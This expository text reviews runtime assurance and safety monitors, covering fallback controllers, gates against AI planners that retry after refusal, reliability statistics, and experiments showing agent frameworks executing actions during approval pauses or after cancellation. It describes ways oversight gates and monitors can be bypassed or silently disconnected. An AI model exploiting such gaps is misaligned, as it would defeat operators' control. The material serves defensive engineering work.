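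The backup also needs protection from the component it is meant to replace. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, and that a fault in the operating system could disable both controllers. One of Sha's remedies is to build the trusted part into a separate programmable chip that does not depend on the operating system.

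### An aircraft needs somewhere to go

Most ground vehicles can become safe by stopping in a suitable place, and a drone that takes off vertically can land and stay there. The backup for a fixed-wing aircraft might instead fly it in circles, which requires airspace free of terrain and other traffic. If none is within reach, the recoverable set may be empty at that point in the flight, leaving the monitor with nothing safe to switch to.

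Circling also uses fuel. Hobbs and colleagues include fuel in the state of a spacecraft that must keep its distance from another. The spacecraft can stay in some orbits around its neighbour with its thrusters off, using no fuel. An aircraft has no equivalent, because it can circle only until its fuel runs out. A proof for an aircraft must therefore either cover a limited time or include a landing, which adds premises about the runway and the weather.

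The F-16 system is designed not to take over during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. The pilot can also interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. Its designers ranked doing no harm and not interfering above preventing collisions, and Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. These choices are sensible for a fighter aircraft, but no guarantee against hitting the ground holds when any of these exceptions applies.

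### Asking again after a refusal

The classical proof considers one proposal at each step. But an AI planner may respond to a refusal by proposing something else, or it may generate fifty candidates and use the first that passes. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects a gate that sometimes makes mistakes. The paper is a September preprint still marked as a draft.

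Each time the planner retries, the gate has another chance to admit an unsafe proposal, just as repeated violations gave the email assistant's judge more chances to err. If the gate wrongly admits 5% of unsafe proposals and its errors are independent, the chance that it admits at least one is 40% after 10 unsafe proposals and 92% after 50. The planner doesn't have to be malicious, since such programs normally retry after a rejection.

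The increase depends on how the errors are related. If the gate wrongly admits either every proposal or none, the chance that it admits at least one unsafe proposal stays at 5%. If its errors never coincide, that chance rises to 50% after ten tries and 100% after twenty. An operator therefore can't work out how often the system will act on an unsafe proposal from the false-admission rate per proposal alone. The car's monitor avoids this problem if its measurements and model are exact, because it will reject an unsafe command however many times the controller repeats it.

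### Certifying the whole set of actions

In Wan and colleagues' solution, the gate produces a set of acceptable actions before it checks any proposal. The designers bound the chance that this set contains even one unsafe action, meaning one that would break the rule or leave the fallback unable to recover. If a proposal is in the set, the machine carries it out. Otherwise, the fallback takes over.

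If the set has a 5% chance of containing an unsafe action, the chance of executing an unsafe proposal at that step is at most 5%, however many proposals the planner makes. An unsafe proposal can get through only if it is in the set, and extra attempts do not change the set. The chance reaches exactly 5% if the planner can see the true state and the set, and picks an unsafe action whenever the set contains one.

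One way to build the set is to start from all the states consistent with the measurements. Suppose the car is moving at 15 m/s and its sensor places the wall between 24.5 and 27 m away. Accelerating for another tenth of a second is safe only if the wall is at least 25.6 m away, which the measurement doesn't guarantee, so the gate excludes accelerating from the set. Coasting needs only 24 m, so the gate can include it. If the gate computes the set without error, the only remaining statistical risk is that the true distance lies outside the measured range.

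Engineers can easily underestimate that risk when the state has many components. If an engineer gives each of 13 quantities its own 95% range and the errors are independent, all 13 ranges are right only 51% of the time. The guarantee must also hold for any planner. Conformal calibration, which Ray used for the email assistant's gate, does not by itself ensure this when engineers use data from one planner's behaviour, because a different planner may lead the machine into different situations.

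Over a whole run, the risks add up. If the chance of a faulty set at step t is at most aₜ, Wan and colleagues prove that

P(the system breaks the rule) ≤ a₁ + a₂ + … + a_T + η.

The last term, η, is the residual risk of the design-time certificate, which is the designers' argument that the fallback works and that the approved actions are safe. The inequality holds even if the risks are not independent, but the bound is useful only if the risk at each step is very small. A machine that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour, so a risk of one in a million per decision gives an hourly bound of 3.6% plus η. With a risk of 5% per decision, the bound reaches 100% after twenty decisions and no longer rules anything out. Designers can avoid adding up thousands of estimation risks by bounding the chance that the true state ever leaves the estimated range during the run.

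The bound stays the same if somebody retrains the planner or replaces it during a run. A worse planner triggers the fallback more often and finishes fewer tasks. But the bound stays the same only if the planner can't influence the check. Wan and colleagues warn against a shortcut that skips certification when the planner reports high confidence, because a planner that always reported high confidence would bypass the check.

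### Situations that look the same

A gate can certify a useful set only if its measurements contain enough information. Imagine a robot whose camera can't distinguish an open doorway from a clean glass door. Driving on is safe in the first case and unsafe in the second. Wan and colleagues prove that any gate facing such a pair must satisfy

a + β + δ ≥ 1.

Here a is the allowed risk of a faulty set when the door is closed, and β is the chance that the gate doesn't permit driving on when the door is open. δ measures how well the gate's information distinguishes the two situations. It is the largest difference in any event's probability between them, so it is 0 if the information is always identical and 1 if the gate can tell them apart perfectly.

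The gate permits driving on with probability at least 1 − β when the doorway is open, and at most a when the glass door is closed. These two probabilities differ by at most δ, so 1 − β is at most a + δ. Rearranging this proves the inequality.

With the camera alone, δ is 0, so a gate that lets the robot through 90% of open doorways must also let it drive into 90% of closed glass doors. Adding a sensor that raises δ to 0.6 lowers the minimum share of glass doors to 30%, and lowering it to 1% requires a δ of at least 0.89. Taking more readings helps only if they differ between the two situations. In a common statistical model with Gaussian noise, the upper limit that Wan and colleagues derive for δ grows with the square root of the number of readings, but it stays at zero if no available reading depends on which situation the robot is in. The pairs of identical tool calls in Ray's experiment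 were a similar case.

No monitor can be both reliable and useful when two situations look identical but require different responses. The robot can still operate safely in ways that don't require it to tell the situations apart while it is running. Its owner can use it only in buildings without glass doors, or it can approach every doorway so slowly that touching glass would do no harm. It can also stop and call for help, which eliminates the risk but means it never drives through an open doorway unaided.

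### The risk that remains in the certificate

Wan and colleagues show that the original Simplex guarantee is a special case of their bound. With one proposal per step, an exactly known state and an exact switching rule, the only remaining term is η, the chance that the certificate fails. The chance of breaking the safety rule is then at most η. This term has to cover hazards such as ice on the road, a damaged wheel or a missing landing site, unless the designers assume they won't occur.

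This result is still substantial because it lets engineers use a controller they can't verify, and retrain it without repeating the proof. They only have to justify claims about a simpler backup and its surroundings. The proofs hold even if the controller is clever or hostile, as long as their premises are true. But they are proofs about a model, and Hobbs and colleagues say the guarantees become invalid when the real system differs significantly from it. They also say that runtime assurance should not replace having some confidence in the main controller. This is good advice because a controller that stays well away from the edge of the recoverable set leaves more room for errors in the model.

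Wan and colleagues do not say how designers should produce the certificate or estimate η. For the car, somebody would have to use tests and operating records to find out how often its brakes fall below the assumed strength and how often its sensor reports the wrong distance.

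## What tests and operating hours can show statistically

A run of successful trials can give a statistical upper limit on the failure rate, and for a kill switch that limit can be low enough to be useful. No feasible amount of testing can show that a system meets a requirement to fail no more than once in a billion hours. Researchers have therefore tried to support stronger claims by combining figures for a monitor with figures for the system it guards.

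### The rule of three

Suppose engineers press a kill switch 300 times and the machine stops every time. The switch may still have a fault that shows up only occasionally. Let p be its probability of failure on demand, or pfd. If the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineers look for the value of p at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

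Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. With 300 successful stops and no failures, the upper limit on the pfd is 3/300, or 1%, at 95% confidence.

The 95% describes the method. If the switch failed on 1% or more of demands, 300 clean stops in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. The true pfd may be far lower, or zero. One failure among the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%. If the engineers then repaired the switch, it would be a different switch and would need another 300 clean stops to bring the limit back to 1%.

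The limit falls only in inverse proportion to the number of trials, so showing a pfd of 10⁻⁴ takes 30,000 stops without a failure. A test rig that performs one stop a minute would need about three weeks. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) puts the practical limit of such testing at about this pfd.

A pfd of 10⁻⁴ is often good enough for a protective function, because demands on it are rare. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a reactor protection channel that faces about two demands a year for 50 years. With a pfd of 10⁻⁴, it has a 99% chance of handling all 100 demands.

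### One failure in a billion hours

A flight-control computer works continuously, so engineers state its failure rate per hour. If the rate is a constant λ, the chance of no failure in t hours is e^(−λt), which drops to 5% when λt is about 3. For functions whose failure could be catastrophic, civil aviation rules require a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour. Testers would need 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years, to support that rate. Running a thousand copies at once would reduce the time to 340 years, provided nobody changed the software.

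Littlewood and Rushby explain the requirement of 10⁻⁹ per hour using a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours in total. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, then allowing about one such failure in the life of the whole fleet limits each condition to a rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Even if the fleet reached retirement with no such failures, its 10⁷ hours would only support an upper limit of 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for each condition, which is 300 times too high.

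A clean record also gives limited assurance about the future. Suppose an assessor initially treats all possible failure rates as equally likely and then observes t hours without a failure. The chance of another s hours without a failure, averaged over the rates that remain plausible, is t/(t + s). After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only 50%, and raising that chance to 99% requires a record of 99,000 clean hours.

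Two papers from 1993 made the general case against statistical claims at this level. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered several ways to reduce the amount of testing required. One is a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs. Butler and Finelli concluded that such models still need too much testing. Another is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, in the hope that the versions won't fail together. But calculations of the combined reliability then assume that the versions fail independently, and experiments can't justify that assumption at such low failure rates.

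Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion about a wider range of evidence, including models that calculate a system's reliability from its structure and informal arguments from good engineering practice. They accepted that different kinds of evidence can support a stronger claim together than alone, but thought that even combined they were not enough to show ultra-high reliability in complex software.

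Neither paper implies that testing software for reliability is pointless. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require this, and Ashmore warns that engineers who only follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk. For a kill switch, a target of one failure in a thousand demands is well within the range where testing works.

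### What counts as a trial

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent and resemble the demands the switch will face in service. Littlewood and Rushby say testing is statistically valid only if each kind of demand occurs exactly as often as in real operation. Testers also need a reliable way to tell whether each response was correct.

Whether trials are independent depends partly on what the testers count as a trial. A reactor protection system may check its sensors many times a second, but Zhao and colleagues count a whole episode as one demand, from the moment the reactor leaves safe operation until it shuts down. Successive episodes are months apart, so treating them as independent is reasonable. Three hundred presses of a kill switch in one afternoon are harder to defend as 300 independent trials, because they share the same battery, room temperature and state of wear.

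Waiting for real demands would solve this problem, but at two a year, collecting 300 would take 150 years. Testers therefore have to create the demands themselves, which means estimating what kinds will occur and how often, and the statistical calculation can't correct errors in those estimates.

### Why two channels at one in a thousand don't give one in a million

A common way to improve protection is to add a second channel, so that either can shut the system down. If each channel has a pfd of 10⁻³, the pair has a pfd of 10⁻⁶ only if the channels fail independently. Experiments since the 1980s have shown that engineers can't assume independence, even for programs that separate teams wrote.

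The usual explanation is that some demands are harder than others. Suppose 1% of demands involve an unusually fast drop in pressure, and each channel fails on a tenth of those and on no others. Each channel then has a pfd of 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³. If nothing else links their failures, both channels fail on a fast drop with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The pair has a pfd of 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴, a hundred times higher than the 10⁻⁶ obtained by multiplying the two channels' pfds.

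In general,

pfd of the pair = pfd_A × pfd_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

where θ is a channel's chance of failing on a particular demand. The covariance is positive when the two channels tend to have trouble with the same demands. In the example it is 9.9 × 10⁻⁵, so it accounts for nearly all of the risk. Measuring it directly seems as hard as testing the pair as a single system, according to Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*. They quote the statistician William Kruskal's advice: "Do not multiply lightly."

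The second channel is still worth having, since it reduced the pfd tenfold in the example. Littlewood and Rushby cite experiments in which such diversity brought considerable benefits on average, but an average over many pairs of programs doesn't give an assessor the figure for a particular reactor.

### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a special case in which multiplication is legitimate. The idea grew out of work one of them did in the early 1990s on the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The Primary Protection System runs on about 100,000 lines of code because it does much more than trip the reactor, such as testing its own hardware and managing its redundant parts. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was free of faults, so the system was required to have a pfd no worse than 10⁻³. The Secondary Protection System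 is hard-wired, has far fewer functions and doesn't depend on software. Either system can trip the reactor.

A device as simple as the secondary system might contain no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if, hardware wear aside, it will never fail critically however long it operates. Since nobody can be certain that a channel is perfect, they assign it a probability of imperfection (pnp), the chance that it contains a fault that could make it fail critically.

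Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. The pair fails only if both channels fail. If B is perfect it never fails, so the pair can fail only when A fails and B is imperfect:

P(pair fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect).

For given values of pfd_A and pnp_B, these two events are independent. Whether B is perfect is settled once its designers have built it, and doesn't vary from one demand to the next. A hard demand may make A fail, but it can't put a fault into B. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

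P(pair fails) ≤ pfd_A × pnp_B.

If A has a pfd of 10⁻³ and B has a pnp of 10⁻², the upper bound on the pair's pfd is 10⁻⁵. Supporting the same figure by testing the pair as a whole would take 300,000 demands without a failure. The bound is pessimistic because it is calculated as if an imperfect B fails every time A does.

The weak point is the pnp. Zhao and colleagues explain it as the chance of drawing a faulty program from an urn that contains every program a comparable team could have written for the task. Nobody can write the program many times over and count the faulty versions, so assessors have to judge the pnp from the channel's simplicity, its formal verification and its tests. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, but admit that nobody has experience of assessing them.

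Clean tests help less than one might hope, since a very small pfd would explain them as well as perfection does. Zhao and colleagues report that, on the most cautious assumptions, even an infinite run of successes doesn't raise confidence in perfection. They propose a weaker claim, that B is "quasi-perfect", meaning that its pfd is below some tiny value ε. If pnqp_B is the chance that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

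P(pair fails) ≤ ε × (1 − pnqp_B) + pfd_A × pnqp_B.

Tests can support this claim more easily, but ε has to be very small. If A has a pfd of 10⁻³ and there is a 1% chance that B is not quasi-perfect, the total is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ when ε is 10⁻⁶, but ten times higher, about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, when ε is 10⁻⁴.

Some causes of failure, such as a mistake in the safety requirements, affect both channels at once. Littlewood and Rushby allow for these with a separate term, C, and bound the pfd of the pair by roughly C + pfd_A × pnp_B. They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, which is also the recommended limit for claims about common-cause faults in British civil nuclear systems. This brings the total in their example to 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both the pfd and the pnp to 10⁻⁴ would reduce their product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would stay just above 10⁻⁵. By comparison, Zhao and colleagues cite a claimed pfd of 10⁻⁹ for the combined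 safety systems of a British reactor design. The argument from a possibly perfect channel can't support that figure unless somebody can justify a far smaller C.

### Monitored aircraft systems and false trips

Littlewood and Rushby extend their argument to designs in which a simple monitor watches a complex aircraft system. If the monitor raises an alarm, other systems ignore the faulty one and, in a suitable design, take over its job. The bounds are now rates per hour:

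- missed failures ≤ M₁ + F × P₁
- false alarms ≤ M₂ + G × P₂

F is the failure rate of the complex system. P₁ is the chance that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss a failure, and P₂ is the chance that it has a fault that could cause false alarms. G is the rate of false alarms if the monitor has the second kind of fault. M₁ and M₂ cover parts that the monitor shares with the complex system, such as sensors.

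If the complex system fails once in 10⁵ hours and P₁ is 10⁻³, missed failures happen at most once in 10⁸ hours, plus whatever the shared parts contribute. A modest claim about the monitor is therefore enough to reduce missed failures a thousandfold. False alarms are harder to limit, because they don't depend on the complex system failing first. Where a false alarm would be dangerous, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that P₂ may have to be about 10⁻⁶. If tests show that G is no more than about 10⁻³, a P₂ of about 10⁻³ may be enough. An assessor finds the overall risk by multiplying the rate of each kind of failure by the harm it causes and adding the results, so a monitor can increase the risk if its false alarms do enough harm.

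A monitor can also raise a harmful alarm without containing any fault. In 1997, the Airbus A300 flying American Airlines Flight 903 stalled repeatedly. Its roll rates really did exceed 40 degrees per second, but a monitor treated such rates as implausible data and a sign that an electronic data link had failed. The resulting reset blanked the pilots' main instrument displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor did what its designers had specified, so a pnp of zero would have made no difference. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that assessors need a separate reliability figure for how well the monitored quantity indicates the hazard.

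### When doubts about the two numbers are linked

The bound on a two-channel system uses the true pfd and pnp, but an assessor has only estimates of them, and doubts about both may have a common source. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the designers understood the requirements. If they did, the pfd is 10⁻⁴ and the pnp is 10⁻³. If they didn't, the figures are 10⁻² and 10⁻¹. The average pfd is then 1.09 × 10⁻³ and the average pnp is 1.09 × 10⁻², and their product is 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. But the average of the product is 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻³, or about 10⁻⁴, so multiplying the averages understates the risk by a factor of about eight.

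Littlewood and Rushby use C to account for this link too. They argue that only a common cause could create it, so if C is large enough, an assessor can treat the remaining doubts as independent.

Littlewood and Povyakalo avoid estimating the link. If an assessor is 95% confident that the pfd is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that the pnp is below 10⁻², the chance that at least one of these claims is wrong is at most 5% + 5%, however the doubts are related. The assessor can therefore be at least 90% confident that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁷, the product of the two bounds.

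This statement of confidence leaves open what happens in the other 10% of cases. The same two claims guarantee only that the probability of the system failing on its next demand is at most about 5%. In the worst case, there is a 5% probability that both claims are wrong together, and when they are, A always fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Povyakalo show how much the guarantee improves if the assessor can claim more.

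| What the assessor adds to the two 95% claims | Upper limit on the chance of failure on the next demand |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 5 × 10⁻² |
| Certainty that the pfd is below 10⁻³ and the pnp below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Certainty that the average of their beliefs about each number is no higher than the value claimed | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |

The second row's figure is about 5,000 times better than the first's because it relies on an assertion of certainty, which may not be based on any extra tests. A regulator should therefore ask what justifies that certainty before looking at the final figure.

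Assessors also have an informal habit of multiplying deliberately pessimistic values for the two channels, hoping that the pessimism makes up for any link between them. Littlewood and Povyakalo prove that adding one standard deviation to each channel's average is pessimistic enough. For example, if each standard deviation is less than four times its average, the true result is less than 25 times the product of the two averages.

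All of these results require one channel to be simple enough that it might be perfect. A spending cap that keeps a running total could plausibly meet that condition, but a language model that judges emails could not, because it is already known to miss some violations.

### A detection rate that changes when the controller learns

A simpler calculation multiplies the rate at which a controller creates hazards by the share that the monitor misses. If a car's controller creates one hazard per 1,000 km and its monitor stops 90% of them, the car should crash once per 10,000 km. Testers could measure the monitor once and reuse the result whenever the manufacturer retrains the controller.

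Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli tested this assumption in a driving simulator in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022). A neural network trained by reinforcement learning drove the car, and a separate monitor without machine learning used laser measurements of nearby objects to trigger emergency braking. Terrosi and colleagues saved five versions of the network as its training progressed and ran each through 2,400 scenarios (150 trips at four levels of traffic, with four random variations of each). They recorded every crash that happened without the monitor, then replayed the run with emergency braking available in the last two seconds to see whether it would have prevented the crash.

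In the lightest traffic, the network's own crash rate fell from 0.95 per km in the first version to 0.29 in the fifth. The share of those crashes that the monitor prevented also fell, from 76% to 57%, although the monitor itself had not changed. The second and fifth versions show the effect most clearly. With twice as many other vehicles on the road, the results were:

| Version of the network | Crashes per km without the monitor | Share prevented by the monitor | Crashes per km with the monitor |
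|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.17 |
| Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.20 |

The fifth version was safer on its own, but the car as a whole crashed 18% more often with it. This happened at all four traffic levels, though the difference was only about 4% in the lightest traffic. An engineer who assumed that the monitor was still as effective as it had been with the second version would have underestimated the car's crash rate with the fifth version by 39%, averaged over the four levels.

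An invented example shows how a car can crash more often after retraining even though its controller creates fewer hazards. Suppose a monitor stops 90% of collisions with parked cars and 20% of those with pedestrians who step out suddenly. Before retraining, the controller creates 80 hazards with parked cars and 20 with pedestrians. The monitor stops 72 + 4 = 76 of them, and the car crashes 24 times. After retraining, the controller creates 10 hazards with parked cars and 30 with pedestrians. The monitor stops 9 + 6 = 15 of these 40, and the car crashes 25 times. If the monitor's success rate for each kind of hazard stays the same, crashes can increase only if retraining makes at least one kind more common.

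Terrosi and colleagues emphasise that their figures don't carry over to real cars. The simulated car was still crashing every few kilometres when they stopped training it, and they set up the experiment so that the monitor's braking could never cause an accident. They present the result as proof that such reversals can happen, not that they are common. That is enough to refute any safety argument that assumes a measured detection rate stays constant. They recommend assessing the controller and monitor together after every change to the controller, which is much more work than testing them separately.

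A possibly perfect monitor would avoid this problem. If a monitor never misses a hazard, it doesn't matter which hazards the controller produces, so the monitor's pnp remains valid after the controller is retrained. Only the controller's failure rate has to be measured again. This is a strong practical reason to keep a monitor simple, but simplicity can't make up for hazards that its sensor can't detect or that leave too little time to brake.

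### Confidence for each situation

Engineers can estimate a separate detection rate for each situation instead of a single overall rate. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes a method for doing this with field data. The method divides the operating domain into situations, such as fog at dusk or rain at night, and counts a component's successes and failures in each. Engineers can collect this evidence for a learned component by running it in shadow mode, alongside the real system but without affecting it.

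With the paper's default settings, CUBICS estimates the success rate after r successes in N trials as (r + 1)/(N + 2). It also reports an uncertainty of 2/(N + 2), which is 1 with no data and shrinks as trials accumulate. When the situation is uncertain, CUBICS splits the observation between the possibilities. If a failure happened in conditions that were 80% likely to be fog and 20% likely to be rain, it counts as 0.8 of a failure for fog and 0.2 for rain.

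Herd and colleagues tried the method on a neural network that detects people and vehicles in images from car cameras.

| Situation | People detected | People present | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 24,650 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 4,242 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 375 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 22 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

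The pooled figure looks very precise, but it obscures the poor result in fog. The fog estimate is rough because the sample includes so few people, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 44%. An engineer might collect more images in fog, or keep the car off the road in fog until those data exist.

CUBICS can also combine the estimates for each situation into one detection rate, weighted by how often each situation occurs. For this dataset the combined estimate was again 65.3%, but with about 21 times the uncertainty of the pooled one, because it includes the uncertainty about rare situations. The weights can be changed to estimate the detection rate in a new place. For a route with clear days 70% of the time and fog at dawn or dusk the other 30%, the expected rate would be about 53%.

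The uncertainties are probably still too small, because the 24,650 people are not independent trials. They appeared in at most 10,000 images, and darkness or blur in one image can hide several people at once. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that failures may cluster within a situation, and that the method counts a missed pedestrian nearby the same as one far away. Ten yes-or-no conditions would create 1,024 situations, most with hardly any data. CUBICS has so far produced estimates only for single components and has not yet combined a monitor's figures with those of the system it guards.

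### When the environment changes

Each of these figures applies only to a particular mix of demands. Suppose the 300 clean stops that supported a pfd of 1% all took place indoors, and the machine moves to a site where 5% of demands will come in freezing weather. If nobody has tested the switch in the cold, it might always fail there, so the upper limit on its pfd rises to 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%. Another 100,000 clean stops indoors would lower the limit only to just over 5%, while 300 clean stops in the cold would lower it to about 1%.

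This remedy works only if someone thinks to include cold as a situation. Herd and colleagues concede that CUBICS can't account for situations its users haven't defined. It also assumes that the failure rate within each situation stays constant. Because it gives old and new observations equal weight, a long record of success can hide a recent decline. If a camera detected 95% of obstacles over its first 10,000 trials and 70% over the next 500, its overall rate would still be about 94%.

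Attackers make the problem harder because they choose the mix of demands the monitor faces. The false approvals that misled most of Ray's judges would not have shown up in a record of honest traffic, however long. To assess a monitor against an attacker, testers need its miss rate on the worst inputs the attacker can find, and random sampling of ordinary use doesn't estimate that.

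## Experiments on monitors and stop controls

A count of successful stops is of little use unless "stopped" means what the operator thinks it means. Experiments on the software that runs AI agents have found that the word often means something else. Other experiments have found alarms that went off without blocking anything. Tests of monitors for car cameras, language models and agents also show how much useful work the monitors block along with the errors.

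### What a stop control implies

Developers usually build an AI agent on an agent framework, a software library that carries out the model's tool calls and keeps track of the run. Most frameworks include stop controls, which let an operator require approval before an action, reject the action, resume a paused run, cancel a run or set a time limit. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), a July preprint, spelled out the guarantees these controls imply and tested six open-source frameworks against them: LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. None of the six met all the guarantees.

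The first tests used no AI model. Khan wrote short, fixed programs that each tested one control. The programs' actions were simulated, and each action added an entry to a log at the moment it became irreversible. Khan also decided in advance what would count as a violation, so each test was a yes-or-no question, such as whether an entry appeared while the run was waiting for approval.

| Control | What it implies | What the tests found |
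|---|---|---|
| Approval | Nothing sensitive happens before the decision | In all five frameworks that ask before acting, an action on a parallel branch happened during the pause |
| Rejection | A rejected action never happens | In the same five, the parallel action had already happened |
| Resume | Each action happens at most once | Two of the five frameworks tested repeated an earlier action |
| Cancellation | Nothing more happens once the operator sees that the run has stopped | In all six, at least one type of tool completed its action afterwards |
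| Timeout | Nothing more happens once the framework reports the timeout | In three of the six, an action happened afterwards |

CrewAI requests human review only after an action, so it has no approval step to test. It also ran past its time limit and reported the timeout only once the late action had finished.

Khan considers the approval failure the most serious. Frameworks often run several branches of a task at once, and the approval step pauses only its own branch. In every run that broke the rule, the action in the parallel branch finished before even a fast operator could have answered the approval request. In one demonstration, a web request reached its destination 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection.

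Khan generated 1,000 random workflows and ran them on LangGraph. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request happened during the pause for approval, but none of the 363 actions that came after the request on its own branch did. The approval step therefore holds back only the actions that depend on it, which may be much less than the whole run.

A framework's maintainers could fairly object that parallel branches exist for speed, and that a developer who wants an action to wait should put it behind the approval step. None of the frameworks formally guarantees the contract that Khan tested, although LangGraph's documentation describes pausing "graph execution", which a reader would naturally take to mean the whole run. Khan leaves it to the maintainers to say which gaps are bugs and which are design choices. In either case, an operator who clicks "reject" and believes that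 nothing happened is mistaken, so the distinction matters little to a safety argument.

Some frameworks avoided particular faults, so those faults are not inevitable. Three of them save completed work and don't repeat it on resuming. The OpenAI Agents SDK doesn't let developers attach its time limit to a tool that it can't interrupt. Whether cancellation worked often depended on details that an operator can't see, such as whether a tool ran on a separate thread, so a successful test with one tool is weak evidence that cancellation will work with another.

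### How often live models run into the fault

Khan then connected four AI models to LangGraph and gave each 300 runs across three tasks that tend to trigger the approval fault. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, a sensitive action happened during the pause. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 70B for 56 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26, while DeepSeek's model had none.

The fault occurs only when a model proposes a sensitive action together with other calls. The test program then put that action on a parallel branch. Every time a model proposed such a combination, the framework failed and the action happened during the pause, so the differences between models reflect how they plan their work.

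The overall rate of 18% also depends heavily on the tasks. Khan examined two models on τ-bench, a benchmark of retail and airline customer service, and found 71 batches of tool calls that included a sensitive action. In the earlier tasks, the models had combined sensitive actions with harmless lookups, but none of these 71 batches did. GPT-4o put two sensitive actions together in 9 of its 52 batches, and Claude never did. More than a third of the retail tasks need at least two sensitive actions, so an operator can't rely on such pairs being rare.

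Khan also collected 13 public reports of related failures, including repeated actions and runs that continued after being cancelled. None describes an action that took place while someone was still deciding whether to approve it. An operator might not notice such an action, or might blame the tool, but how often the fault occurs in real deployments remains unknown.

### A gate outside the framework

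Khan's fix is SoundGate, a separate program that must allow each action before it takes effect. SoundGate holds an action until the operator decides, blocks it if the operator rejects it, and also blocks duplicates and any action from a cancelled run. When Khan sent the actions from the same 1,200 runs through SoundGate, none took effect during a pause. If the runs are independent, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 0.25%, though only for tasks like these. SoundGate added about a millisecond to each write.

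The result depends on complete mediation, which means that every tool's actions must pass through SoundGate. If a developer forgets to connect one tool, its actions are as unprotected as before. Khan describes two ways to make the operating system enforce the connection for network traffic, but these don't cover shared files or messages between programs on the same machine. The 1,200 runs can't show whether a company has connected all of its tools, because Khan connected them all for the experiment.

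The machine-checked proofs for SoundGate's core are about a model of the program, not the code itself. Khan compared the model with the code over 12 million operations and found no differences. This test is strong evidence that the code matches the model, but it doesn't prove it.

Replacing the framework might not remove the need for a gate. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, an engine that records completed steps so that a program can recover from a crash. Temporal didn't repeat actions after a restart, but it still ran an action on one branch while a parallel branch waited for approval. This behavior is consistent with Temporal's documentation.

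### Alarms that never reached the block

A monitor can also fail after it correctly detects a problem. In one version of NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for filtering language model output, a detector reported a match for a forbidden text pattern, but the toolkit let the output through because nothing connected the match to the decision to block. Testing the detector's accuracy would not have revealed this failure.

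In the October preprint *Monitor-Validity Failures*, Liao (2026) looked for public repairs to software that monitors language models and agents, and ran the versions from before and after each repair. Liao gave both versions the same harmless marker, placed only where the repair had made a difference, then checked whether the monitor saw the marker and, if it was supposed to act, whether it did.

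Liao confirmed 18 failures in 11 project groups. In 14 of them, the failure affected an enforcement decision, such as blocking an output or pausing for a person. The breaks occurred at different points between the evidence and the decision:

- In five cases, the evidence was in a place where the monitor didn't look for it.
- In five, the monitor's result didn't lead to the intended action.
- In four, the software had conflicting descriptions of the same event and the monitor relied on the wrong one.
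- In four, the monitor didn't inspect a newer type of input, such as images or live streams.

These failures are easy to overlook because the application keeps working and the monitor still appears to be switched on. Liao examined five of the cases more closely, and ordinary functional tests passed in all of them. In two, even a test of whether the marker had reached the monitor would have missed the problem, because the fault occurred after that point.

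The 18 cases can't show how common these failures are, because Liao selected failures that could be reproduced reliably, and a search that starts from repairs can't find a fault that nobody has noticed. A check of 55 randomly chosen software changes confirmed no failures, and a later check of 300 recent changes confirmed one additional failure. Neither figure measures how many deployed monitors are currently disconnected. The cases do show that a detection rate can't be treated as a blocking rate, because a software update can leave a monitor detecting things that the system no longer blocks. Operators can check for this by sending a known marker through the whole system after each update and seeing whether it triggers the block.

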